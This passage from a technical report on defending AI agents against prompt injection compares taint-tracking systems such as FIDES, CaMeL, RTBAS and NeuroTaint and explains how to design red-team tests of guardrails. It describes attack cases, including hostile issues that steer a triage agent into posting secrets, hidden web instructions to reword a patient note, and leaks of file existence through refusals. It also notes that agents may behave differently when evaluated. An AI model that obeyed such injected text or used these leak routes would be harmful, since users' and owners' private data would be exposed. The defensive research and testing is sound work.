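| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
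| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Simple average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

With policy checks on both agents, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent, but far fewer than the basic agent completed without checks. FIDES did worse in the travel environment because the policy allowed many travel tools to run in an untrusted context. The checks therefore didn't reduce the basic agent's task completion there, while FIDES still had to work with variables, which GPT-4o often confused.

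With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, the lead over the basic agent grew to 16 points, and FIDES's score in the travel environment rose from 41 to 68 per cent. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably handle the variables better. But they would not help with tasks the policy is meant to block, such as making a bank transfer according to instructions in an untrusted file.

The count of zero successful attacks depends partly on the researchers' judgement. AgentDojo's checks recorded three successes against FIDES with policies on. Costa and colleagues inspected such cases by hand and reclassified them. In some, FIDES had blocked the tool call but AgentDojo still counted the attack as a success. In others, the policy permitted the action, or the attack changed some text without changing what the agent did.

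Costa and colleagues also knew in advance where every attack would arrive, and they used this knowledge to set the labels, marking a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. An organisation labelling its own data would not have this knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that the policy checks work when the labels are right, but it gives little indication of how often people will get the labels right. Wang and colleagues class the FIDES paper as an unrefereed preprint, whereas the paper on its closest rival, CaMeL, has passed peer review.

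### CaMeL writes the plan first

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL fixes a flaw in the two-model pattern. Willison says he had not known about the flaw in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

In one example, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The meeting notes contain his email address and the document's name. The quarantined model extracts the address from the notes, but a hostile line in them could make it return the attacker's address instead. The substitution would be hidden from the privileged model, which would carry out the correct plan but send the document to the attacker.

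In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It receives only the user's request, so no tool output can influence the program. For Bob's document, the program would fetch the notes, use the quarantined model to extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it.

An interpreter, the software that runs the program, then calls the tools and tracks which values came from which. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how each value carries tags that record where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a policy. An email policy might allow messages only to trusted addresses. Since Bob's address came from notes that others could have edited, the interpreter would ask the user to approve the message, unless the address was already on a trusted list.

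These programs are usually short. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo tasks averaged about 52 lines of code and five tool calls.

For the triage agent, the program might read the issue, use the quarantined model to identify the relevant source file, read that file, have the model draft a reply, and post it. A hostile issue could make the quarantined model name `.env` as the relevant file, and the passwords could end up in the draft. But the draft would then be restricted to people who can read the private repository, so the interpreter would block it from being posted publicly. The issue also couldn't make the agent change a file, because the program has no step for that.

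In FIDES, the main model chooses each step after seeing the previous result, so it can adapt more easily when a tool returns something unexpected. CaMeL's model writes its program before seeing the results, so it needs an exact description of what every tool returns. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that AgentDojo's tool descriptions lacked this information. The researchers added it, as had been done for CaMeL's original evaluation, and consider this a modest job that a team does once for each set of tools.

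CaMeL also separates plan from data less strictly when a program fails, because it tries again using the error message from the failed attempt. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that the new attempt starts with clean labels, although the error message may depend on data from the earlier one.

### What CaMeL achieved on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues claim that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, but they say it does not fully solve prompt injection. Users still have to write and maintain the policies, and frequent approval requests can tire them.

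*SecureClaw* (2026) later tested CaMeL on the full benchmark, using an adapted version of its released code. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks when there was no attack. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 and let four attacks through.

*The LLMbda Calculus* reports a similar loss on AgentDojo's banking tasks. CaMeL completed 37.5 per cent of them with its policies on, about half as many as with them off. But some attacks succeeded when the policies were off.

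Both papers present a competing system, so the teams behind them had a reason to want CaMeL to look impractical. Adapting someone else's code can also break things that worked in the original. Still, two separate teams found that agents completed far fewer tasks with CaMeL's protection, and Costa and colleagues found a comparable drop with FIDES.

The choice of model also affects the result. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL with five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the share of ordinary tasks CaMeL completed varied by more than 20 percentage points across the models. Comparing FIDES's score on GPT-4o with CaMeL's score on another model therefore can't show which design is better.

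### Microsoft's 2026 prototypes

Microsoft has since built prototypes that add labels to tools developers already use. The prototypes send the labels in a metadata field that MCP provides, so a program that doesn't understand labels can still use the tools.

One prototype changes GitHub's MCP server, which gives agents access to repositories. When a developer switches the feature on, the server labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. Each result gets a single label, which covers an issue's title, author and text. The rule is simple enough to apply automatically, but it would mark a stranger's text as trusted if an employee pasted it into a private repository.

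GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, can read these labels. With an experimental setting turned on, it keeps a context label, updates the label after every tool result and checks it before certain actions. The setting applies policies to only some of the GitHub server's tools and doesn't yet support other MCP servers.

For other servers, Microsoft has published a gateway that sits between the agent and the server and adds the labels. For each tool, someone has to describe the output format, write a function that works out the labels and choose a policy. So far, Microsoft has done this for selected tools in its own workplace products.

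One of the sample policies covers messages in Microsoft Teams. If the context is trusted, the agent may send the message. Otherwise, the policy engine looks up the channel's members, and the agent may send the message if all of them are permitted to read it. If some are not, the software asks the user whether to send it and names the people who would gain access, so the user gets a specific question rather than a general request to approve a tool call.

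Microsoft can also derive rough labels and rules from hints that many MCP tools already provide, such as whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it. This avoids writing a policy for every tool, but the results are less precise.

Microsoft released the third prototype on 20 May 2026 as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. The prototype includes FIDES's variables and quarantined model, and by default it hides untrusted results from the main model. When an action breaks a policy, the software either blocks it or asks a person for approval. Microsoft's documentation describes a trial mode that tracks labels without blocking anything, so a team can find out which legitimate tasks a policy would interrupt.

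The feature currently works only in Python, though Microsoft plans a version for .NET, its programming platform. The quarantined model can answer a single question but can't hold a longer exchange. Approval requests name the tool and the label that caused the problem, but don't show the full history of the data. If the main model reads an untrusted issue directly, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the issue.

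Microsoft's pages give different defaults for the output of an unlabelled tool. The May announcement says the software treats it as trusted and public, while the documentation says untrusted and public. Treating it as untrusted is safer against prompt injection, but neither default protects secrets. If a developer forgot to label the triage agent's tool for reading private files, the software would treat passwords from those files as public, and the rule against posting private data would not stop a comment that contained them. Teams should therefore test every tool that reads private data, even if they keep the default settings.

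Later releases have not yet made these prototypes a settled standard. According to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the public documentation for the GitHub server's label code, the code only defines the labels, and a separate service enforces them. According to the same page, this package, published in May, is missing from the latest version of its module, but GitHub may have moved or renamed it rather than dropped the feature.

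In July, GitHub (2026) updated the server to support a new version of MCP that no longer keeps sessions between an agent and a server. This change should not disrupt Microsoft's design, because the agent's program stores the context label and sends it with each call.

GitHub and OpenAI have proposed standard trust and sensitivity labels for MCP. The proposal was still a draft in March, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. Microsoft says it will work with the MCP community on a proposal of its own. Without an agreed standard, two servers can label the same kind of data differently, and a developer who connects an agent to both has to reconcile their labels.

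## Where does taint tracking fail, and what does it cost?

Taint tracking can mark data that no untrusted text influenced, which makes the agent stop or ask for approval needlessly. It can also miss data that untrusted text did influence, which can let a harmful action go ahead. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other.

### Over-tainting

Over-tainting means marking more data as untrusted than necessary. Agents that work in a loop are especially prone to it, because one untrusted message taints everything that follows. Suppose a coding agent reads an outside web page at the third step of a hundred-step task. The remaining 97 steps then count as untrusted, including those that have nothing to do with the page. If ten of them require a trusted context, the agent has to give up or interrupt its user ten times.

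Too many interruptions can weaken security. In *RTBAS*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise OpenAI's GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT) for asking users to confirm every tool call. They argue that tired users start approving requests without thinking, or abandon the system.

The triage agent's comments may contain only public data. This rule causes no interruptions until the agent reads a private file. After that, even a reply taken entirely from public documentation needs approval. Starting a new run for each issue at least stops one issue's label from affecting the next.

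Costa and colleagues say that marking everything as tainted is sound, meaning that no influence goes unmarked, but may be too conservative. On AgentDojo, policy checks reduced the number of tasks agents completed. Over-tainting explains only part of this drop, because some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text, which the policy is meant to prevent.

An organisation can block dangerous actions without tracing data precisely. FIDES and CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in tests on AgentDojo, and neither needs a list of every route untrusted data could take. NVIDIA considers tracing almost intractable for fully autonomous agents, which is still true of making such a list in advance and of identifying precisely which parts of a prompt influenced a reply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026) calls the second task an open problem and concludes that, for now, the output has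 to carry the labels of all the inputs.

### Attempts to mark less

In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024), Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues proposed passing on only the labels of inputs that influenced the answer. This is the less strict method that Costa and colleagues left out of FIDES. Generating the answer again from only those inputs ensures that it can't draw on any others.

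The method has one version for documents retrieved into a prompt and another for a model that predicts words partly from similar stored passages. In tests with an agent, the method did better than a baseline in more than 85 per cent of cases. The baseline, which was fairly weak, asked the model itself to predict the right label. The figure does not measure how many labels were correct.

The search can take a lot of computation because n documents have 2ⁿ possible subsets, and Zhong and colleagues point out that a simple version may have to try them all. They estimate that the faster version needs 16 to 64 extra model calls with four to six levels of label. They also object that the method labels a single response but doesn't specify how labels pass through later tool calls.

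RTBAS, their own system, chooses the relevant passages before the model acts:

1. A screener reads the conversation and selects the passages that matter for the next step.
2. The software combines the labels of those passages.
3. It hides every passage whose label is more restrictive than the combined label.
4. The model proposes a tool call from what is left.
5. If the policy does not allow a call with the combined label, the software asks the user.

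For example, the coding agent might have read an untrusted web page before its user asks it to rename a local file. The screener would leave out the page, the software would hide it from the model, and the agent could rename the file without approval. If the screener wrongly left out a page the task needed, the agent might fail, but the page's text still couldn't reach the model. If it wrongly included the page, the user would get an unnecessary approval request. Zhong and colleagues therefore argue that the screener's mistakes can't compromise security.

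The argument covers the hidden text itself. But the screener reads that text, so a hostile page might still affect which other restricted passages the software hides.

Zhong and colleagues tried two screeners. One is a language model that judges which passages matter. The other uses a small open model's attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output. They trained the second screener on 40 AgentDojo cases, so its results on AgentDojo may be too favourable.

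With GPT-4o, RTBAS blocked every attack that broke its policy. When there were no attacks, the judge reduced task completion by 10 per cent and the attention screener by 7.4 per cent. Completion fell most on the Slack tasks, to 22 per cent with the judge and 33 per cent with the attention screener, because many of those tasks involve acting on text from untrusted websites. In these tests the software skipped every call that needed approval. Real users would complete more tasks by approving some calls, but they might also approve an attack.

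A second test covered accidental leaks of private data in 37 hand-made cases about payments, flights and shopping. The table converts the published error rates into numbers of cases. The paper's definitions of the two rates are the reverse of how it uses them, so the table follows the use.

| Method | Needless requests | Missed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every tool call | 11 | 0 |
| Hide all private data and never ask | 0 | 19 |
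| RTBAS with a judge | 3 | 4 |
| RTBAS with attention scores | 6 | 4 |

When a request is missed, the agent carries on without private data that the task needed, such as a card number for a flight, because the software has hidden it. A missed request therefore does not mean a leak. The judge also identified the exact categories of private data behind a tool call 70 per cent of the time. The attention screener did so 57 per cent of the time, about the same as assuming that every call used all the private data.

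RTBAS roughly doubles the cost and time of running an agent. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, its judge raised the average cost from 1.5 to 3.2 cents and the time from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds.

More recent work measures how much an input influences the output. *GIF* (2026) slightly changes the numbers that represent a passage inside the model and measures how far the model's output probabilities move. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) sorts model calls into five levels, from those that pass on none of the input to those that preserve its wording. A translation would rank high on such a scale and a yes-or-no answer very low. But someone still has to decide how much influence is too much, and even a yes-or-no answer may be enough to approve a bank transfer.

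### How a tracker can miss a flow

A tracker that searches for copied text can miss a paraphrase, unlike one that marks everything regardless of wording. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that reads a web page with a hidden instruction to reword a confidential patient note in polished language and include it in its report. The report reveals the diagnosis and treatment without repeating the note's sentences.

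Untrusted text can also influence a decision without appearing in the result. In another of their examples, an agent normally passes its search results to a tool that runs code. An attacker writes in one of those results that company rules require the agent to submit everything to an outside address first, so the agent calls a different tool to send it. The data it sends is the ordinary research material, so searching it for the attacker's words may find nothing.

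*SPA* (2026) handles this kind of influence when the agent writes a plan in advance. Suppose a plan for the triage agent says to close an issue if the text mentions an old version. The request to close it contains none of the stranger's text, but the stranger has decided whether it happens. *SPA* gives each step s the label:

λ(s) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the data the step uses, and pc is the label of the conditions that led to it. If the issue is untrusted, so is the decision to close it. *The LLMbda Calculus* warns that leaving out pc is especially dangerous for agents, because text can be both data and instructions, and an attacker can leak information efficiently through the agent's choices. A looping agent has no written condition to inspect, so the software has to treat the whole prompt as a possible influence.

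Taint tracking can also miss untrusted data that is saved to memory. If the triage agent saves a note about a hostile issue without the taint label, the next run will load the note as trusted text. Storing the label with the note fixes this but spreads over-tainting, because every later run that loads the note becomes untrusted too.

### Leaks through refusals

Even a refusal can reveal information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that follows instructions in a hostile text and tries to read `/etc/shadow`, a protected file where Linux systems keep password data. The software blocks the attempt and returns "permission denied". It would have returned "file not found" if the file didn't exist, so the agent now knows that it does. The agent can then email that fact to the attacker without having read any of the file's contents.

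One such fact may be worth little, but an attacker can test many files and collect the answers. If each attempt has only two possible replies, n attempts can reveal up to n bits. The agent could also use a calculator tool to encode the answers as a number before sending them, which would hide the connection.

The triage agent's rule about public data does not prevent this. A refused read returns no private content, so the context label stays public and the agent is allowed to post a comment saying it lacks permission to open a certain file. Requiring a trusted context for comments would block that comment, but it would also block every other reply to a stranger. Returning the same error for forbidden and missing files is a simple partial fix.

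Chinaei's Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM) records each refusal and links it to the agent's next tool call. A policy can then treat that call as though the refused action had influenced it. ARM can't detect whether it did, so by design it marks some harmless calls. In Chinaei's test, ARM blocked all three attacks, which a tracker that followed only returned data had missed. Three chosen scenarios can demonstrate the problem, but they can't be used to estimate how often ARM would interrupt legitimate work.

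### Reconstructing influence from logs

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint to analyse a finished run and find where untrusted data was paraphrased, influenced a decision or passed through memory. It uses the agent's logs to graph where data came from, including data saved in earlier sessions. For each sensitive action, it checks whether text from an untrusted source reappears, word for word or with a similar meaning.

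If NeuroTaint finds no match, it uses a language model to predict whether the agent would have taken the same action with neutral text in place of the source. The model also reports its confidence. This can identify a decision that the source influenced, but it relies on one model's prediction of what another would have done.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted data reaches or influences a sensitive action. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent and took the majority result.

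| Result on 400 scenarios | NeuroTaint | FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| Flows missed | 13 | 92 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Precision | 92.1% | 50.5% |
| Recall | 93.5% | 54.0% |

NeuroTaint missed 7 of 42 cases in which the agent had rewritten text over several steps, 3 of 40 in which untrusted data had influenced a decision, and 2 of 30 in which data had passed between sessions or agents. Most of its false alarms came from 14 tests in which the output covered the same topic as the untrusted source but didn't derive from it, all of which it wrongly flagged. An organisation whose agents read many documents on one subject could therefore see a much higher rate of false alarms than NeuroTaint's overall rate.

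Flows are probably also rarer in real workloads than in TaintBench, where half the scenarios contain one. If one run in a hundred contained a flow, the same error rates would produce eight or nine false alarms for every real detection.

The FIDES baseline seems weaker than FIDES itself. In FIDES's basic planner, the chosen tool and all its arguments take the label of the whole conversation, so a poisoned search result would taint every later call. Yet the baseline missed 23 of the 40 influenced decisions. It also flagged nothing on four frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses, possibly because it did not recognise their tools. On InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two older benchmarks that measure unsafe actions, NeuroTaint and the baseline scored almost the same. The results show that NeuroTaint can find hidden influence in a test its own developers designed, but they are poor evidence that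 FIDES misses it.

A flow can also be harmless. Almost every useful reply from the triage agent depends on a stranger's issue, so NeuroTaint could correctly flag most of its runs. Cai and colleagues therefore tried having a second model judge whether each action in the 203 flagged scenarios was unsafe. Claude Opus 4.6 raised no false alarms in this role, but the two stages together missed 21 of the 200 real flows.

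With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 54.7 per cent. Stronger models may ignore an attack, so that no data reaches a sensitive action, but TaintBench still counts that scenario as a missed flow. The figure therefore can't show how well NeuroTaint audits newer agents.

### Sinks that nobody listed

Someone has to tell a taint tracker which actions are sensitive. If the triage agent's team forgets to list the agent's saved notes as a sink, no check will run when the agent writes to them. A policy engine can block every tool that has no policy, but then someone has to write a policy for each tool before the agent can use it.

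AgentSecGraph, a tool presented in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026), offers some help with this inventory. It examines an agent's source code without running it. Despite the paper's title, the tool starts from a predefined list of sensitive operations, such as running commands and writing files. For each operation, it looks for inputs that could reach it and for guards around it, such as a list of permitted commands.

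Cui ran AgentSecGraph on 67 public repositories and found 23,866 sensitive operations in 51 minutes on a laptop. The tool found a possible path from an outside or agent-controlled input for 41 per cent of them and a possible guard for 13 per cent. It found such paths for 84 per cent of file writes, but for 11 per cent of calls to external tools and 2 per cent of browser actions. Such paths may be rare in the last two categories, or the analysis may have missed them. Cui warns against reading any of these figures as a vulnerability rate.

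The preprint gives no false-alarm or miss rates. It reports that the full analysis kept 91.1 per cent of the relevant security information across nine test cases, compared with 20 per cent for a list of operations alone and 40 per cent for a simpler graph. The list and the simpler graph were made by removing information from the full analysis, so they were bound to do worse.

Separately, Cui confirmed 22 sensitive behaviours by reproducing them. One was a vulnerability and one awaited disclosure. Cui did not class the other 20 as vulnerabilities because they had protections. This suggests that a team can use the tool to decide where to look, but still has to investigate each result.

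### Guarantees and estimates

An organisation needs to know whether a system can stop an action or only help explain it later.

| System | When it works | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES and CaMeL | Before each tool call | A guarantee, if the labels and policies are right |
| Siddiqui and colleagues' method | When the model answers | A less restrictive label, but no check on tool calls |
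| RTBAS | Before each tool call | A guarantee under the same conditions, with some needless or missing requests for approval |
| *SPA* | Before a plan runs | A check of every step, including the conditions that lead to it |
| ARM | Before each tool call | Fixed rules, with a rough assumption about what a refusal influenced |
| NeuroTaint | After the run | An estimate of which source influenced which action |
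| AgentSecGraph | On source code | Evidence for a reviewer, without a verdict |

NeuroTaint could help a team investigate a leak, but it can't retract a comment the triage agent has already posted. Its audit adds no delay for the user and takes about a quarter of a second for each unit of the run.

The word "probabilistic" means different things for *The LLMbda Calculus* and NeuroTaint. *The LLMbda Calculus* calls its guarantee probabilistic because a language model's output is partly random. The guarantee is, roughly, that restricted data does not change the probabilities of what an observer can see, leaving aside whether the program finishes. It is a mathematical statement about every run the rules cover. NeuroTaint's findings are probabilistic in the ordinary sense that any one of them may be wrong.

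### What labels cannot prevent

Even a security guarantee depends on how data is labelled. In one AgentDojo case, RTBAS did not track a possible injection because it was in text written by the user, which RTBAS treated as trusted. Zhong and colleagues regard this as a limitation of every information-flow system.

Policies that look reasonable for each tool alone can also leave gaps when the tools are used together. Zhong and colleagues imagine one tool that may send private messages and another that returns sent messages labelled as public. The agent could send a private file to its own user, read it back as public data and post it anywhere. A team therefore has to check what each tool writes against what other tools later read.

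An agent can cause harm without taking a forbidden action. For example, a hostile web page might lead it to give its user false medical advice or recommend a fraudulent supplier. *SPA* applies a policy to what the agent displays and can remove the parts that break it. But a label records where text came from and who may read it, not whether the text is true. A policy that removed everything from untrusted sources would stop an agent from summarising the web.

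### The work of labelling

Zhong and colleagues expect labelling to burden developers, but they don't estimate the hours. AgentDojo's travel agent gives some idea of the work. It has 28 tools, and with Microsoft's gateway each would need a description of its output, a function that assigns labels and a policy, which makes 84 items to write or choose. Someone would also have to review them whenever a supplier changed a tool.

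More detailed labels reduce over-tainting but take more work. A team could mark a whole email as untrusted, or label the sender, subject and body separately. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the sender field might count as trusted because its strict format leaves no room for instructions. That seems too generous for an agent that replies to strangers, since an attacker can write from their own address.

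Teams can automate some of the labelling. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labelling web text by the site it came from and giving less restrictive labels to signed documents from known maintainers. A person still has to decide which sites and maintainers to trust.

For a small agent, removing a permission may take less work than tracking its data. If the triage agent can't read the private repository, its team doesn't need labels to keep that code out of public comments.

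## How should a red-team test of a guardrail be designed?

A red-team test of a guardrail measures how often attackers reach a particular sink with the guardrail on and with it off, and how much ordinary work the agent still completes. The threat model identifies the sink, which is the public comment for the triage agent's worst path.

### Goal, access and attempts

Before the test starts, the team writes down the attacker's goal, access, knowledge, and number of attempts. For the triage agent, the goal could be to make a fake secret from the private repository appear in a public comment. Writing this down first leaves little room to argue later about whether a near miss counts as a successful attack.

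The attacker in this test can open issues and read the replies. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model: full access to its internals, access to its output with the probabilities behind it, and access to the output alone. A stranger on GitHub has only the last. But the paper also follows an old security rule and assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. This is sensible for the triage agent, since a patient attacker can work out what a filter blocks by filing issues and reading the replies.

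The test should allow as many attempts as an attacker could make under the other controls. If the agent answers at most ten issues a day from one account, an attacker would need ten days to make a hundred attempts from one account, or one day with ten accounts. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers a large computing budget because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all. An organisation that also wants to know how much effort it takes to break the defence can report the results after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts.

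The test runs in an isolated copy of the system with fake data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them, so the copy should look like the real system, with ordinary repository names and a history of old issues.

### Comparing runs with and without the guardrail

The team needs four sets of runs.

| | Guardrail off | Guardrail on |
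|---|---|---|
| Attacks | How often the attacks work at all | How often they still work |
| Harmless tasks | How much the agent normally completes | How much of that work it still completes |

If the attacks fail even with the guardrail off, the test shows nothing about the guardrail. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a failed attack provides that a system is safe. It provides none if the attack method works equally often against safe and unsafe systems. If the method succeeds 90 per cent of the time against an unsafe system and 10 per cent of the time against a safe one, a single failure cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine (0.9 ÷ 0.1). Prompts that succeed once in a thousand tries against an unsafe system, and half as often against a safe one, would have to fail about 4,400 times to provide the same evidence.

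The runs with and without the guardrail should use the same attacks, agent version and settings. *PACE* (2026), a paper on controlling an agent's tools by tracking where its data came from, specifies such pairs and an exact McNemar test for comparing them. This test ignores every attack that had the same result both times. Suppose that of 20 attacks, eight succeed only with the guardrail off, one succeeds only with it on, and the other 11 have the same result in both conditions. If the guardrail made no difference, the nine changed results would be like nine coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as eight to one would happen about 4 per cent of the time. Repeating each attack several times in both conditions also helps, because a model's output varies from run to run.

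Comparing attack success rates from two different tests is much riskier. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which system is safer rest on rates that measure different things. If one vendor counts any suspicious reply as a successful attack and another counts only stolen data, the vendor with the lower rate may have the weaker guardrail.

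### Scoring what the agent did

The score should come from the state of the test copy. Code can search every public comment for the fake secret, much as AgentDojo's checks look for a bank transfer or a sent email. The agent's own account of its behaviour is poor evidence, because the agent can claim to have refused a request after posting the secret, or agree to a request that the guardrail then blocks.

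An exact search misses a secret that the agent has reworded or encoded, so the team should also log every tool call and have someone read the comments from runs in which the agent opened the private file. The team should check apparent successes too. Nasr and colleagues inspected theirs by hand to make sure the attacks had not merely exploited a weakness in the scoring.

The log should also show why an attack failed. The model may have ignored the hostile text, the guardrail may have blocked the tool call, or the test software may have crashed. *PACE* reports the rate of technical failures separately and removes a result from its main table if that rate exceeds 5 per cent. If technical failures were counted as failed attacks, an unreliable test environment would make the guardrail look better than it is.

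### Fixed lists and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack list measures regression, meaning whether a change has broken something that used to work. The team runs the same attacks after every change to the model, the prompt or the tools. If an attack that used to fail now succeeds, the change is probably responsible.

A fixed list of attacks is a poor measure of a guardrail's resistance because it contains only attacks that someone has already thought of, and developers can tune the guardrail until it blocks them all. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes static lists as putting an upper limit on a system's security without proving it, which means they can reveal that a system is weak but can't show that it is strong.

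Measuring a guardrail's resistance requires attacking the one that is in place. An adaptive attacker sees how close each attempt came to succeeding and uses that to choose the next one. The attacker can be a person, a search program or a model trained to write attacks. Nasr and colleagues used such methods to break 12 published defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. They found that people were the most effective attackers, but large-scale human testing is expensive.

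*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a red-team test that was kept fair by developing attacks on a random selection of user tasks and measuring them on tasks that had been held back. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute ran the test on an agent in AgentDojo's office environment. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The model dates from 2024, so little can be inferred from these figures about current agents, but the results on the held-back tasks show that the attacks did not depend on the details of the tasks used to develop them. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

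According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that worked on more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A team that runs its agent on several models can therefore save effort by developing attacks against the most robust model and then trying them on the rest. Any attack that succeeds goes onto the fixed list.

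### Reading the attack success rate

Six leaks in 300 attempts give an attack success rate of 2 per cent. The true rate could be higher or lower, and a 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from 0.9 to 4.3 per cent. *PACE* and *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, both use this method.

An average can hide a dangerous attack. If one hostile issue succeeds in 9 of 90 attempts and another in 9 of 10, pooling the attempts gives a success rate of 18 per cent, while averaging the two issues' rates gives 50 per cent. *Cortex* defines both measures separately. CAISI recommends also reporting a separate rate for each of the attacker's goals, because its average of 57 per cent covered both sending a harmless email and running a malicious program.

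If no attack succeeds, the result still allows for a success rate above zero. With a true rate of p per attempt, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a red team makes 300 attempts and none succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. This estimate uses the rule of three, which medical researchers also apply to side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30, and adds that a reader should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies to a red team that reports no leaks.

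One per cent per attempt is a lot if the attacker can keep trying. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the triage agent's leak rate per attempt would have to be below about 0.05 per cent. By the rule of three, testers would need nearly 6,000 attempts without a leak to show this.

No practical number of attempts is enough to measure the rate of very rare failures. Kaur calculates that 520 clean results barely help to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.05 per cent, so a test of that size can't show whether a new guardrail has halved a rate this low. But one leak that the team can reproduce proves that the path is open, however many other attempts failed.

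### When the attempts are not independent

Three hundred attempts might consist of ten attacks, each run 30 times. If an attack's wording almost entirely decides whether it works, the repeats add little, and the result is closer to ten failed attacks than to 300. The upper bound on the attack success rate after ten failures is about 26 per cent.

Repeated attempts at the same attack can be far from independent. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attempt had had an independent 57 per cent chance, the rate would have risen to nearly 100 per cent. Evidently some attacks kept failing however often CAISI repeated them, while others failed at first but succeeded on a later attempt.

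Attempts in an adaptive attack depend on each other, because the attacker learns from each failure. *Cortex* therefore counts a whole adaptive campaign, with its own fixed budget, as one trial. A red team that makes 300 attempts in three campaigns of 100 has three trials, which is far too few for the rule of three. The team can still report that all three campaigns failed, and describe who carried them out and what they knew.

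*PACE* estimates uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, so that several attacks on the same task don't count as separate evidence. This doesn't help when every attack failed, because every resample is then all zeros and the resulting interval has zero width. *Cortex* warns that a zero-width interval doesn't mean there is no uncertainty.

Even when the attempts are independent, the bound covers only the kinds of attack the team sampled. If all 300 issues were in English, for example, the 1 per cent bound does not cover issues in other languages. A real attacker will look for attacks the sample left out, so a report should describe the sampled attacks alongside the bound.

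### Counting false alarms

A detector can catch nearly every attack and still be of little use, because attacks are rare and most of its alerts may be false. Suppose agents make 1,000,000 tool calls, of which 100 are attacks, and a detector catches 95 per cent of these but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 95 attacks and 9,999 harmless calls, so fewer than 1 in 100 alerts will be for a real attack.

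| | Number of calls | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless calls | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Fewer than one in a hundred alarms is real. At a minute each, a person would need about 168 hours to check them all. On a test set of 100 attacks and 100 harmless calls, the same detector would raise about 96 alarms, 95 of them real, and would look excellent.

For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless call in 10,500. By the rule of three, a team that runs 300 harmless tasks without a false alarm has shown only that the rate is probably below 1 per cent, which in this example could still mean almost 10,000 false alarms. Showing that the rate is probably below one in 10,500 would take more than 31,000 harmless calls with no false alarm. Few teams can write that many by hand, but they can replay recorded calls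 from ordinary use through the detector without letting it block anything.

### Testing taint labels

A taint-tracking policy gives the same decision whenever the labels are the same, so a team needs to check whether the labels are right and whether every tool has a policy, rather than make hundreds of attempts to estimate how often the policy works. To do this, the team plants a harmless marker at each source, moves it through the agent, and checks which label it carries when it reaches each sink.

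The triage agent's threat model lists four outside sources and three sinks, which makes 12 source-to-sink routes to check. A fake secret in the private repository adds another source for testing the secrecy labels. The real model might never take some of these routes, so the team can temporarily replace it with a script that always requests the same tool calls.

| What to test | How to test it | What counts as a fault |
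|---|---|---|
| Sources | Plant a different marker in each one | A marker enters the prompt without the untrusted label |
| Rewriting | Have the model summarise or translate a marked passage | The new text has lost the label |
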